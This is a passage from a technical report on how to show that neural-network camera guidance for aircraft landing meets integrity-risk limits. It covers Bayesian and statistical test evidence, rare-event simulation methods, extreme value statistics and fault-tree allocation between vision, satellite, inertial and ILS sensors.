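If $a$ stays at 1, $b$ acts as a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the system before the test. To claim even odds that the system will survive the next million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours, so the test supplies a thousandth of the evidence.

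A good record for the development method doesn't justify that much credit. If all $n$ of a method's products have succeeded, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of similarity.

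They accept that extremely reliable products exist, and mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But they argue that nobody can know a complex product is that reliable before it has seen a great deal of use. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. The same approach seems right for camera guidance, since a test programme could support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ at best.

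### Conservative Bayesian inference

The answer depends heavily on $a$ and $b$, and an assessor can rarely defend exact values for them. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the risk is at most $\varepsilon$". Of all the prior distributions consistent with this statement, CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

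Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the result for self-driving cars. If the test shows no failures, the worst prior puts the stated confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above the permitted risk $p$. The confidence that the risk is within the limit after $n$ successes is therefore at least

$$C = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

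Suppose the limit is the Category I figure of 2×10⁻⁷ and the developer aimed for a tenth of it, 2×10⁻⁸. These are the failure-free approaches needed to reach 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the system meets the developer's target | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.4 million |
| 80% | 8.7 million |
| 90% | 4.2 million |
| 94% | 1.1 million |

Prior confidence shortens the required test considerably, but a test of realistic length still adds almost no confidence. For example, 10,000 successful approaches raise a prior confidence of 90% to 90.02%.

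90% confidence that a new network fails less than once in 50 million approaches would also be hard to justify. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A landing system could do the same if it had a simple monitor with its own source of position, but then most of the confidence would come from the monitor.

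A single failure sharply lowers the confidence a test can support. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no system can have a risk below 10⁻¹⁰. If the system completes 4.2 million approaches and fails on the next, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 1%. Getting back to 95% takes another 38 million approaches without a failure. The drop is steep because the prior may put all the good systems at a risk of 10⁻¹⁰, where a failure within about 4.2 million approaches would be extremely unlikely, so a bad system explains the failure much better.

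More recent work applies CBI to the monitors that supervise learned systems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They find that even cautious use of a failure log can lead to overconfident conclusions if the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In one case, the assessor knows the failure types but has a lower limit only for the combined failure rate. A single failure then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further testing cannot restore it.

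The paper's failure targets are illustrative, so it provides little information about how reliable real monitors are. The advice about logs applies directly to landing, where a false alert reduces continuity and a missed error reduces integrity.

### Why counting images doesn't help

A test for Category I would need 15 million approaches, even if each approach supplied 1,500 independent images. The permitted risk is per approach, so the permitted rate per image is 1,500 times smaller, and the test would need 1,500 times as many images as approaches. The 15 million images from 10,000 approaches would therefore not be enough.

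The images aren't independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each test fails with probability $x$, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability $\lambda$. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-(1-\lambda)nx}$$

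when $x$ is small and the run is much longer than a typical burst of failures. Independent tests would give $e^{-nx}$, so the effective sample size is about $(1-\lambda)n$. If a dangerous error lasts 30 frames on average, $\lambda$ is 29/30, and the 1,500 images of an approach count as only 50. The three-second spacing that Balduzzi and colleagues found for ordinary errors gives the same number.

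An assessor who doesn't know $\lambda$ can include that uncertainty in a CBI calculation. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to complete a long test without failing.

Whole approaches are correlated too, since many of them use the same runway. Suppose a network fails in 1% of approaches at a few unusual runways and never fails elsewhere. A developer tests it on 50,000 approaches at each of 300 randomly chosen runways, 15 million approaches in total, and sees no failures. The developer can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of runways are of the unusual kind, because the test sampled just 300 runways. The average risk could still be 1% of 1%, or 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the Category I limit.

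Survey statisticians calculate the effective sample size for such clusters as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of approaches per runway and $\rho$ is the correlation between approaches to the same runway. For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the probability that an approach fails, given that another approach to that runway has failed. It is 0.01 in this example, so the 15 million approaches count as 30,000. More flights to the same 300 runways would never raise that number, although more runways would.

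The developer could instead seek approval only for the 300 runways tested. No runway would then be new to the network, but showing that each one meets the limit would take 15 million approaches per runway. Approaches in the same weather and light also form clusters. If 200 aircraft land towards the same low sun on one afternoon, their approaches are closer to one test of that light than to 200.

Retraining the network restarts the count of approaches. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a software fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, so confidence in the fixed version has to come from running it for a long time. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so there is even less reason to assume that whatever worked before still works. With the fleet in the first table, each new version would need another eight years of testing.

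Some of the old evidence may still count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a car's winter driving record supports a claim about its safety in summer. In their example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The car's software stays the same throughout, and they leave software updates to future work. A developer therefore can't yet apply their ratio to a retrained network, for which earlier evidence might well count for less.

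### Generalisation bounds

Another proposal is to use a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the failure rate on new images derived from performance on the training images. EASA and Daedalean examined such bounds for aviation networks in joint reports in 2020 and 2021. The simplest version extends the zero-failure formula and shows why these bounds tend to be loose.

A single network with a failure rate above $p$ gets $n$ independent images right with a probability of at most $e^{-pn}$. But training chooses one network out of a huge number $M$ of possible ones, and may choose one that merely happens to fit those images. To rule this out for all $M$ networks at once, the bound has to add up their probabilities. Requiring $M e^{-pn} \le 0.05$ gives

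$$p \le \frac{3 + \ln M}{n}$$

ResNet18, the network that Valentin and colleagues used for most of their tests, has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, $\ln M$ is about 240 million. With their 10,093 training images, and even assuming no training errors, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 24,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 2×10⁻⁷ would take about 10¹⁵ images.

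The bound is so loose because it must hold for every possible distribution of images and every set of weights, including those that memorise the training images. Tighter bounds replace $\ln M$ with something much smaller, but they don't remove the 3. A developer can eliminate the extra term by testing the finished network on new images, which gives $3/n$ again. Even with the million independent images that Balduzzi and colleagues assumed in their illustration, a developer could show at best that the failure rate is below three in a million images. Like conformal prediction, neither kind of bound covers conditions that are missing from the sample.

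### How ILS and satellite systems avoid the test

ILS and satellite systems did not have to pass a billion-landing trial. The design analysis that ICAO accepts instead for ILS works because engineers can break the system into parts whose failure rates they can measure, and then combine those rates:

| Evidence | ILS and satellite systems | A network that finds runway corners |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Known component and signal faults, with rates from analysis or service records | No complete list of misleading images, and no measured fault rates |
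| Independent monitor | Receivers at known positions compare the signal with its correct value | Residual tests use the same keypoints, so the check needs another source of position |
| Design assurance | Engineers trace each software function to a requirement and test it | Possible for the pose solver and the code that runs the network, but not for individual weights |

The monitor is the easiest of these to supply if the aircraft has another sufficiently accurate position source. The lack of a list of failure modes is harder to make up for, because an engineer can analyse what happens when an ILS transmitter drifts but has no comparable way to predict which shadows will make the network misplace a runway corner.

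Supporters of neural networks could object that no one has demonstrated a failure rate for conventional aviation software either. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour excluded software faults. They also quote a 1992 draft of DO-178B, the aviation software standard, which set no numerical limits for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy figures. The standard relies instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far short of the assurance needed.

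The objection is fair on the numbers alone, since it would be inconsistent to demand a measured 10⁻⁹ from a network and only a sound process from the code beside it. But the same process would give less assurance for a network, because a reviewer can compare each function in ordinary code with what it is supposed to do and can't check a network's weights in a similar way. The network's errors also count towards the integrity budget, which is a numerical limit.

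### What regulators ask for

According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are developing guidance that adapts existing certification principles to machine learning. The work covers model validation, data quality, transparency, human oversight, lifecycle management and in-service monitoring. Developers would have to establish a model's limits and show that its behaviour near them doesn't create unacceptable risk. ARP6983/ED-324, the machine-learning standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, likewise concentrates on the development process.

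These requirements address weaknesses in the evidence for vision systems. Rules on data quality could expose a test set with no images taken in low sun, and in-service monitoring could slowly gather the fault statistics that protection levels need. But complying with a process does not produce a failure probability, so an applicant who wants to use a protection level at 2×10⁻⁷ would still have to justify the fault rates that go into it.

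Military Aerospace expects manufacturers to begin with narrow applications and expand as they gain experience. For camera guidance, that could mean keeping it switched on but not in control while the crew uses ILS, and recording every disagreement between the two. On runways with an ILS, such flights could reach the 30,000 approaches needed for a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ without exposing passengers to the network's mistakes. They would provide less information about runways without an ILS, where demand for camera guidance is greatest.

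## Estimating rare failures by simulation and extreme value statistics

A developer can't fly 15 million test approaches but can simulate a great many. EASA already accepts simulated landings as evidence for automatic landing systems, and statistical methods can estimate how often a rare failure occurs from far fewer runs than a direct test needs. Extreme value statistics instead extrapolates from the largest errors in ordinary test data.

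### Simulated landings in the autoland rules

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives acceptable probabilities for each kind of bad touchdown:

| Event | Average probability | With one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
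| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The average column applies when wind, weight, guidance errors and the other variables all vary as they would in service. The last column applies when one of them stays at its most adverse value.

The manufacturer simulates landings to show that the system meets these figures, and flies real ones, typically about 100, to check that the aircraft behaves as simulated, including in strong wind. A hundred landings are too few to measure a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the wind never reaches the limit during the tests, EASA may accept four landings at 80% of that limit or more, provided that they match the simulation and leave enough margin.

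The regulator supplies the models of the guidance signal. EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) models ordinary ILS errors as smoothed random noise plus a random misalignment of the beam, which for a Category II or III localizer has a standard deviation of 1.5 m at the threshold. It models a fault as a ramp. The beam drifts past the monitor's limit, and the error lasts until the time-to-alert runs out. The applicant has to find the start time and drift rate that push the aircraft furthest off its path. Most of the ILS values come from ICAO's Annex 10, so ground monitors help keep the real signal within the simulated range. The FAA's *AC 20-191* also contains wind and GBAS models for simulated landings.

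No equivalent of EASA's models of ILS and GBAS guidance exists for vision. EASA warns that a demonstration with one navigation aid may not be valid for another, and advises against relying on its ILS model above 500 feet. An applicant who uses a different model of GBAS guidance must document it, relate it to Annex 10 and take responsibility for its validity. A camera supplier would presumably have the same duty, but Annex 10 sets no limits on a runway's appearance.

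### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The developer first describes how often each set of conditions $x$ occurs in service, as a probability distribution $p(x)$. The simulator draws its conditions from another distribution, $q(x)$, which favours the dangerous ones. Each failure then counts with a weight of $p/q$:

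$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ includes every condition that can cause a failure.

Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs in one approach in 10,000, and the developer simulates it in half of 10,000 runs. Each failure in these conditions then has a weight of 1/5,000. If ten of these 5,000 runs fail and no others do, the estimated risk is 2×10⁻⁷. Plain sampling, which draws conditions from $p$, would take about 50 million runs to produce ten failures.

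But one failure among the 5,000 ordinary runs would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a thousandfold, to 2×10⁻⁴. If none of those runs fail, they show only that the network fails in fewer than about 6 in 10,000 ordinary approaches. The estimate of 2×10⁻⁷ is therefore sound only if the developer already knows where the network fails.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used an algorithm to search for conditions in which a neural runway detector fails. They tested the detector on images from the X-Plane simulator, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The algorithm fits a statistical model of where the detector fails, then chooses new test points to explore uncertain regions, refine the edges of the failure regions and sample inside them. The detector failed in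 571 of 999 runs, and the estimated failure probability was 5.8×10⁻³. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs.

This is one of the few published failure probabilities for a runway network, but it isn't an integrity risk. A failure meant that the detector missed the runway, which reduces availability or continuity, and each run used a single image instead of an approach. The search also left out weather, time of day and different runways. The final figure comes from the fitted model's predictions, so it would omit any failure region that the 999 test points missed.

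Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. They assumed that the approach angle has a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the detector failed only above 5 degrees, increasing the standard deviation to 0.6 degrees would make failures about 14 times as likely.

A good $q$ is harder to find when a failure develops over many time steps, as it does in a landing. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a network to choose each disturbance according to the system's current state. They compared it with plain sampling and with the cross-entropy method, a common way of improving $q$ step by step. Each trial used 50,000 runs, and 10 million plain runs supplied the reference value:

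| System | Failure probability | Average error, plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23×10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59×10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.96×10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls to only one side. Its estimates were about half the true failure probability and varied little between trials, so repeating the calculation would not have exposed the error. A landing simulation that found failures from glare but not from parallel runways could also give consistent estimates that are too low. The collision avoidance test assumed perfect detection of other aircraft, which the system normally detects by camera, so the test provides no evidence about the reliability of a vision network.

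*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review, describes importance sampling as a way to estimate the probability of near mid-air collisions, but cautions that such techniques give no guarantee because they don't necessarily cover every scenario. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a limited guarantee that, after a finite number of runs, the estimator's error is within a known limit at a stated confidence. This limit accounts for the randomness of the sampling, but not for a mistake in $p$ or in the simulator.

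### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. For example, a height error above 10 m requires an error above 5 m first, and that requires one above 3 m. The probability of the failure is the product of the probabilities of passing from each level to the next. With 1,000 runs per level, the procedure is this:

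1. Simulate 1,000 approaches in random conditions and score each by how close it comes to failure, for example by its largest undetected height error.
2. Keep the 100 approaches with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level, which an approach exceeds with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to the conditions of these 100 approaches and simulate them again. Accept a change with a probability that depends on how likely the new conditions are in service, and only if the score stays above the level. Otherwise, count the old approach again. Continue until there are 1,000 approaches above the level.
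4. Use the best 100 of these to set the next level, and repeat until the level reaches the failure.

Nine levels with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁹, the Category III integrity risk, after about 9,000 runs. If the samples are independent, the relative error of the estimate is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{9\,(1-0.1)}{0.1\times 1000}} \approx 0.28$$

Plain sampling would need about 1.2×10¹⁰ approaches for the same precision. At 1,500 images per approach and 30 images per second, the network would take about five days to process the 9,000 approaches and almost 20,000 years to process the 1.2×10¹⁰ approaches.

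The samples are correlated because each new simulated approach is a modified copy of an old one. If 1,000 of them give only as much information as 300 independent samples, the relative error rises to about 52%. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate substantially wrong.

*Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System* (Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel, 2016) applied the method to a small aircraft, with touchdown limits adapted from EASA's rules. It used 500 samples per level, or roughly 3,500 simulated landings for each limit. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the relative error was about 35%, and plain sampling would need about 8 million landings for the same error. The angle between the nose and the runway direction at touchdown had a 10⁻⁶ probability of reaching 2.5 degrees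 or more, and the bank angle had the same probability of reaching 3.6 degrees or more. Both values are within the limit of 5 degrees.

This is good evidence that the method works for autoland simulations. It is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe, because Mumm and colleagues cut off the mean wind at 5 knots, which excludes about 70% of the crosswinds in their distribution. They also left out all sensor errors except a small altimeter error, although sensor errors are the main concern with camera guidance.

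Subset simulation works only if the score rises gradually towards failure. A network's error in each image makes a poor score because it doesn't reliably indicate what the aircraft will do. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examined TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images, and found that some large prediction errors never led to a system failure, probably because the rest of the system could handle them. A score based on the aircraft's path would be better. Jia's simulation in *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (2023) could supply one, since it uses a neural pose estimator to guide the aircraft all the way to landing.

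Some failures may have no warning signs even in the aircraft's path. Suppose haze gradually increases the height error and causes a failure in one approach in a billion, while in one approach in a million the network suddenly places a runway corner on a painted line and fails. The first 1,000 runs have only a 0.1% chance of including the painted-line failure. If they miss it, the procedure keeps the haziest approaches, makes them hazier and reports a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, with a calculated relative error of about 30%. The true risk is about 1,000 times higher.

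A developer who knows about a sudden failure can sometimes find a score that changes gradually as the failure approaches. With two parallel runways in view, for example, the computed position jumps by 300 m when the wrong runway's confidence score exceeds the right one's, but the difference between the two scores changes gradually. Subset simulation could use that difference. Because the developer has to know about the failure to choose such a score, the method is useful for failures that engineers have already identified in a hazard analysis, but much less useful for finding new ones.

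### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's most likely path to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning for this search. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, and the simulator computes the result. The algorithm receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, plus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total reward.

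Researchers used the method to test ACAS X, the system chosen to replace the TCAS collision warning system on airliners. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure in these tests as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Because the simulator was complicated, the algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead of controlling each disturbance directly.

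In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the method to neural networks that control an aircraft from images. They point out that proving a network robust on individual images doesn't show what happens when its outputs affect the images that follow. A landing system has the same feedback, because a height error changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next view of the runway.

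Adaptive stress testing finds a failure and its likelihood, not the total probability of all failures. Delecki and colleagues note that searches of this kind tend to converge on a single failure. A thousand less likely paths could together be far more probable than the one the search finds. The method is therefore better suited to improving a landing system, or to choosing cases for importance sampling, than to showing that the system meets a risk limit.

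### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Extreme value statistics needs no simulator. The peaks-over-threshold method uses only the errors above a high threshold $u$ and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

$$P(X > u+y \mid X>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail falls. The tail is exponential at $\xi=0$, heavier when $\xi$ is positive, and ends at a finite maximum when $\xi$ is negative. For a wide range of error distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as the threshold rises. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) explains the difficulty of choosing a threshold high enough to keep ordinary errors from distorting the fit but low enough to leave sufficient data.

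If a fraction $\zeta$ of errors exceeds the threshold, the bound at probability $p$ is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right], \qquad \text{or } u+\sigma\ln\frac{\zeta}{p} \text{ when } \xi=0$$

Suppose a developer takes the largest height error from each of 10,000 independent approaches, and 100 of them exceed a threshold of 3 m. With a scale of 0.5 m, these are the bounds at 10⁻⁷:

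| Shape | Distance above the threshold | Height error bound |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.5 scale units | 5.3 m |
| 0 | 11.5 scale units | 8.8 m |
| 0.2 | 45 scale units | 25.5 m |

The system meets the 10 m alert limit if the shape is 0 but misses it by a wide margin if the shape is 0.2, and the data are barely enough to distinguish the two. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) notes that the standard theory of maximum likelihood fitting holds for shapes above −0.5. Under that theory, the shape's standard error is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ exceedances, or 0.1 here. An estimate of 0 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2, which covers every shape in the table. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take 10,000 exceedances, which would require a million approaches.

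Satellite navigation engineers adopted extreme value statistics because older methods would need several decades of observations to assess a probability of 10⁻⁷, as *GNSS integrity achievement by using extreme value theory* explains. *EVT-SIAM* describes an industrial tool that applies these statistics to SBAS errors without assuming that the errors are Gaussian.

In *The Generalized Extreme Value Statistical Method to Determine the GNSS Integrity Performance*, Kannemans (2010) used three months of data from EGNOS, the European SBAS, at a fixed site in the Netherlands. He took each day's largest ratio of vertical error to protection level and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, whose shape parameter controls how heavy the tail is. The estimated shape parameter was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.22. The estimated probability that the error exceeds the protection level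 was 1.1×10⁻⁵ per day, or once in about 250 years. If the shape parameter were 0 and the other parameters stayed the same, the probability would be about 5×10⁻¹⁶ per day.

Giving more weight to the largest ratios reduced the estimate by a factor of 17, from 1.1×10⁻⁵ to 6.3×10⁻⁷, using the same data. Kannemans recommends using the more cautious of the two fits, but the published results for hazardously misleading information include only the weighted one. Even the higher estimate is below ICAO's integrity requirement, which Kannemans converts to 1.1×10⁻⁴ per day. It seems reasonable to conclude that EGNOS met the requirement in fault-free operation, but the exact probability means little because it depends so heavily on the weighting.

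Large errors can also follow a different pattern from ordinary ones. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) reports a Galileo satellite whose range errors were mostly within 2 m but reached 26 m, and a GPS satellite whose errors were mostly within 5 m but reached only 15 m. Fitting a single tail to data from many runways could hide similar differences between runways.

Errors from a new kind of fault may not follow the fitted tail. If the network detects a parallel runway instead of the correct one in one approach in a million, the 10,000 approaches in the example have only a 1% chance of including one of these errors. The fit would probably give a bound of a few metres to a few tens of metres, while the real error at a probability of 10⁻⁷ is 300 m.

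As with ARAIM, the developer can treat such faults separately and use the fitted tail only for ordinary errors. The tail then has to be accurate down to a probability of perhaps 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁵, the bounds in the example are 6.5 m for a shape of 0 and 10.5 m for a shape of 0.2, much closer together than at 10⁻⁷. This is probably the best use of extreme value statistics for camera guidance, though the developer still has to find the fault rates by other means.

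### From the simulator to a real runway

A failure probability estimated in simulation can be wrong for real approaches if the simulator samples scenes in the wrong proportions or renders them unrealistically. Weather records and flight data can correct the proportions. Rendering errors are harder to correct because nobody knows which image details affect the network's estimate. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on X-Plane images did poorly even on other virtual images.

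Moss and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of simulated cases that are safe to fly, flying them, and comparing the outputs. This could reveal large differences quickly. It also leads to a bound, if each real approach has a simulated twin in the same conditions:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, but the twin succeeds})$$

If 100 paired approaches include no case where the real approach fails and its simulated twin succeeds, the probability of such a case could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. A simulated risk of 10⁻⁹ would then support a real risk of no more than about 3%. Reducing the probability bound to 2×10⁻⁷ would take 15 million pairs without such a case, which is as many real approaches as a direct test would need.

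Another bound avoids this by comparing how often scenes occur. If no scene is more than $M$ times as common in reality as in the simulator, the real risk is at most $M$ times the simulated one. With $M=20$, a simulated risk of 10⁻⁸ would be enough for Category I. But if the renderer can't produce a certain reflection from a wet runway, $M$ is infinite and the bound no longer applies.

EASA accepts about 100 landings as validation of an autopilot simulation used to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶. This is reasonable because an autopilot's touchdown point usually changes smoothly with wind and weight, so agreement at 100 points is informative about the conditions between them. The same number of landings is weaker evidence for a neural network, whose output can change abruptly after a small change in the image. Even for autopilots, EASA restricts extrapolation. Flight tests at an airport 5,000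 feet above sea level can support simulated landings up to 8,000 feet, but tests at 9,000 feet extend only to 10,000, and at 11,000 feet EASA gives no credit for simulation.

More modestly, simulation could support a limit on keypoint errors, like the limits on range errors in GAST D. A developer could model those errors as EASA models ILS faults, for example as two corners that drift by 20 pixels over five seconds and stay wrong until the monitor raises an alert. Simulated landings in which the fault starts at the worst moment would then show which keypoint errors the aircraft can tolerate. These simulations would need no renderer, and about 100 flights could validate them in the usual way. The developer would still need real images to estimate how often those keypoint errors occur.

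## Dividing the permitted risk between vision, inertial, satellite and ILS guidance: evidence from fault trees

An airliner with a camera system will normally also have an inertial unit, a satellite receiver and perhaps an ILS receiver. The integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷ per approach then applies to the combined guidance, and the designer must decide how much of that risk to allot to each sensor. Designers usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram that puts an unwanted event, such as hazardously misleading information, at the top and the failures that can cause it below.

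The branches of the tree meet at gates. At an OR gate, any one of the failures causes the event, so small probabilities add. At an AND gate, all the failures have to happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \approx p_A + p_B, \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = p_A\,p_B$$

Which gate applies depends on how the aircraft uses its second sensor. Suppose each of two sensors stops working in one approach in 100 and gives wrong guidance without warning in one in 10,000:

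| Arrangement | Guidance lost | Guidance wrong, no alert |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second sensor as a backup | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both in one filter, without a fault monitor | 10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Second sensor as a cross-check | 2×10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ or less |

A filter that combines two sensors keeps working when one of them stops, but an error in either one can corrupt the position. If the sensors are used to cross-check each other instead, an error goes unnoticed only when both are wrong in the same way, but the approach has to end if either sensor stops.

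### Landmarks as extra satellites

A fault monitor can make the combined filter much safer than the table suggests. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Vision-Aided RAIM*, add camera measurements of landmarks to the satellite ranges and run the usual residual test on all of them. Their example is Linzhi airport in China, where mountains sometimes leave only four satellites in view, one too few for RAIM. The camera measures the angle $\theta_{12}$ between two landmarks a known distance $d_{12}$ apart, and the cosine rule relates this angle to the ranges $m_1$ and $m_2$:

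$$m_1^2 + m_2^2 - 2\,m_1 m_2\cos\theta_{12} = d_{12}^2$$

Three landmarks give three such equations, enough to find three ranges.

In one simulated approach, the vertical protection level fell from 56 m to between 22 and 40 m, depending on the image resolution. That is low enough for APV-I, and for LPV-200 with the higher-resolution images, but not for APV-II. The test also detected a 50 m error in one satellite range 97.5% of the time, up from 84.3%. These results come entirely from simulation with Gaussian image noise. Fu and colleagues leave protection levels for vision faults to later work, so the smaller bounds don't yet fully account for errors in the added vision sensor.

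The satellite and camera measurements also aren't independent, because the system corrects the camera ranges by comparing them with the satellite position at the start of the approach, while many satellites are still in view. The correction is meant to remove errors caused by a wrong value for the distance between landmarks. The simulated landmarks are about 170 m apart, so an error of 10 cm in that distance changes a range of 8 km by almost 5 m. But if the satellite position is wrong by 20 m along the line of sight when the correction is made, the corrected camera ranges are wrong by 20 m too, and still by about 5 m when the aircraft is 2 km away. The residual test treats satellite and camera errors as uncorrelated, so it would give too much weight to agreement between the two.

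### Cross-checking satellites and ILS

C2Land, a German research project, uses cameras mainly to check satellite positions. According to TU Braunschweig's *Optically aided autonomous landing of eVTOLs and fixed-wing aircraft*, these positions are generally accurate enough for landing, but an aircraft can't verify them below about 200 feet without complex equipment on the ground. C2Land compares them with a position from visible-light and infrared cameras. The system finds the runway's edges, threshold and centreline mostly with conventional image processing, and its developers prefer algorithms that could pass certification under current standards. AIN (2019) reports that C2Land made its first automatic landing with vision-assisted navigation in a DA42 light aircraft at Wiener Neustadt on 21 May 2019. This showed that the parts work together, but a single landing provides almost no evidence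 about integrity.

Tonhäuser and colleagues presented an integrity concept for image-based landing in 2015. Thys and colleagues describe it as extending AIME, a method that checks satellite measurements against the predictions of an inertial filter, to several optical sensors. C2Land's cross-check benefits from the AND gate only if the camera has no influence on the position it checks. TU Braunschweig also describes filters that merge results into a joint position. If a camera error had already shifted this position, the camera would be a poor check on it.

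A camera could check ILS in the same way. *Vision-aided integrity monitor for precision relative navigation systems* (2015) develops a general monitor of this kind that needs only one camera. ILS is probably the most independent sensor to pair with a camera, because reflections from a taxiing aircraft bend radio beams without changing how the runway looks, and low sun, which can impair the camera, does not affect the beams. If an ILS of unproven integrity gave false guidance in one approach in 100,000 and the camera missed one such error in 100, the risk of undetected false guidance would be 10⁻⁷ per approach.

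But if the camera can stop an approach, its false alarms add to the continuity risk. At Level 2, the localizer and glide path transmitters together already account for the whole permitted risk of 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds, which leaves no allowance for the camera. It could still warn the crew, who would then decide whether to continue.

### Continuing after a satellite or ILS failure

VISION, a joint European and Japanese project, developed a filter that uses the camera to continue an approach after other guidance degrades or fails. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* (Watanabe, Manecy and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on the delay from image processing. If an image takes 0.2 seconds to process, an airliner moves 14 m before the result arrives. Because the system triggers the camera, the filter has the capture time immediately and can prepare the correction while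 the image is being processed. Watanabe and colleagues validated the filter in simulation and planned drone flights. They aimed to maintain precision, and a filter that corrects for delay can still accept the wrong runway.

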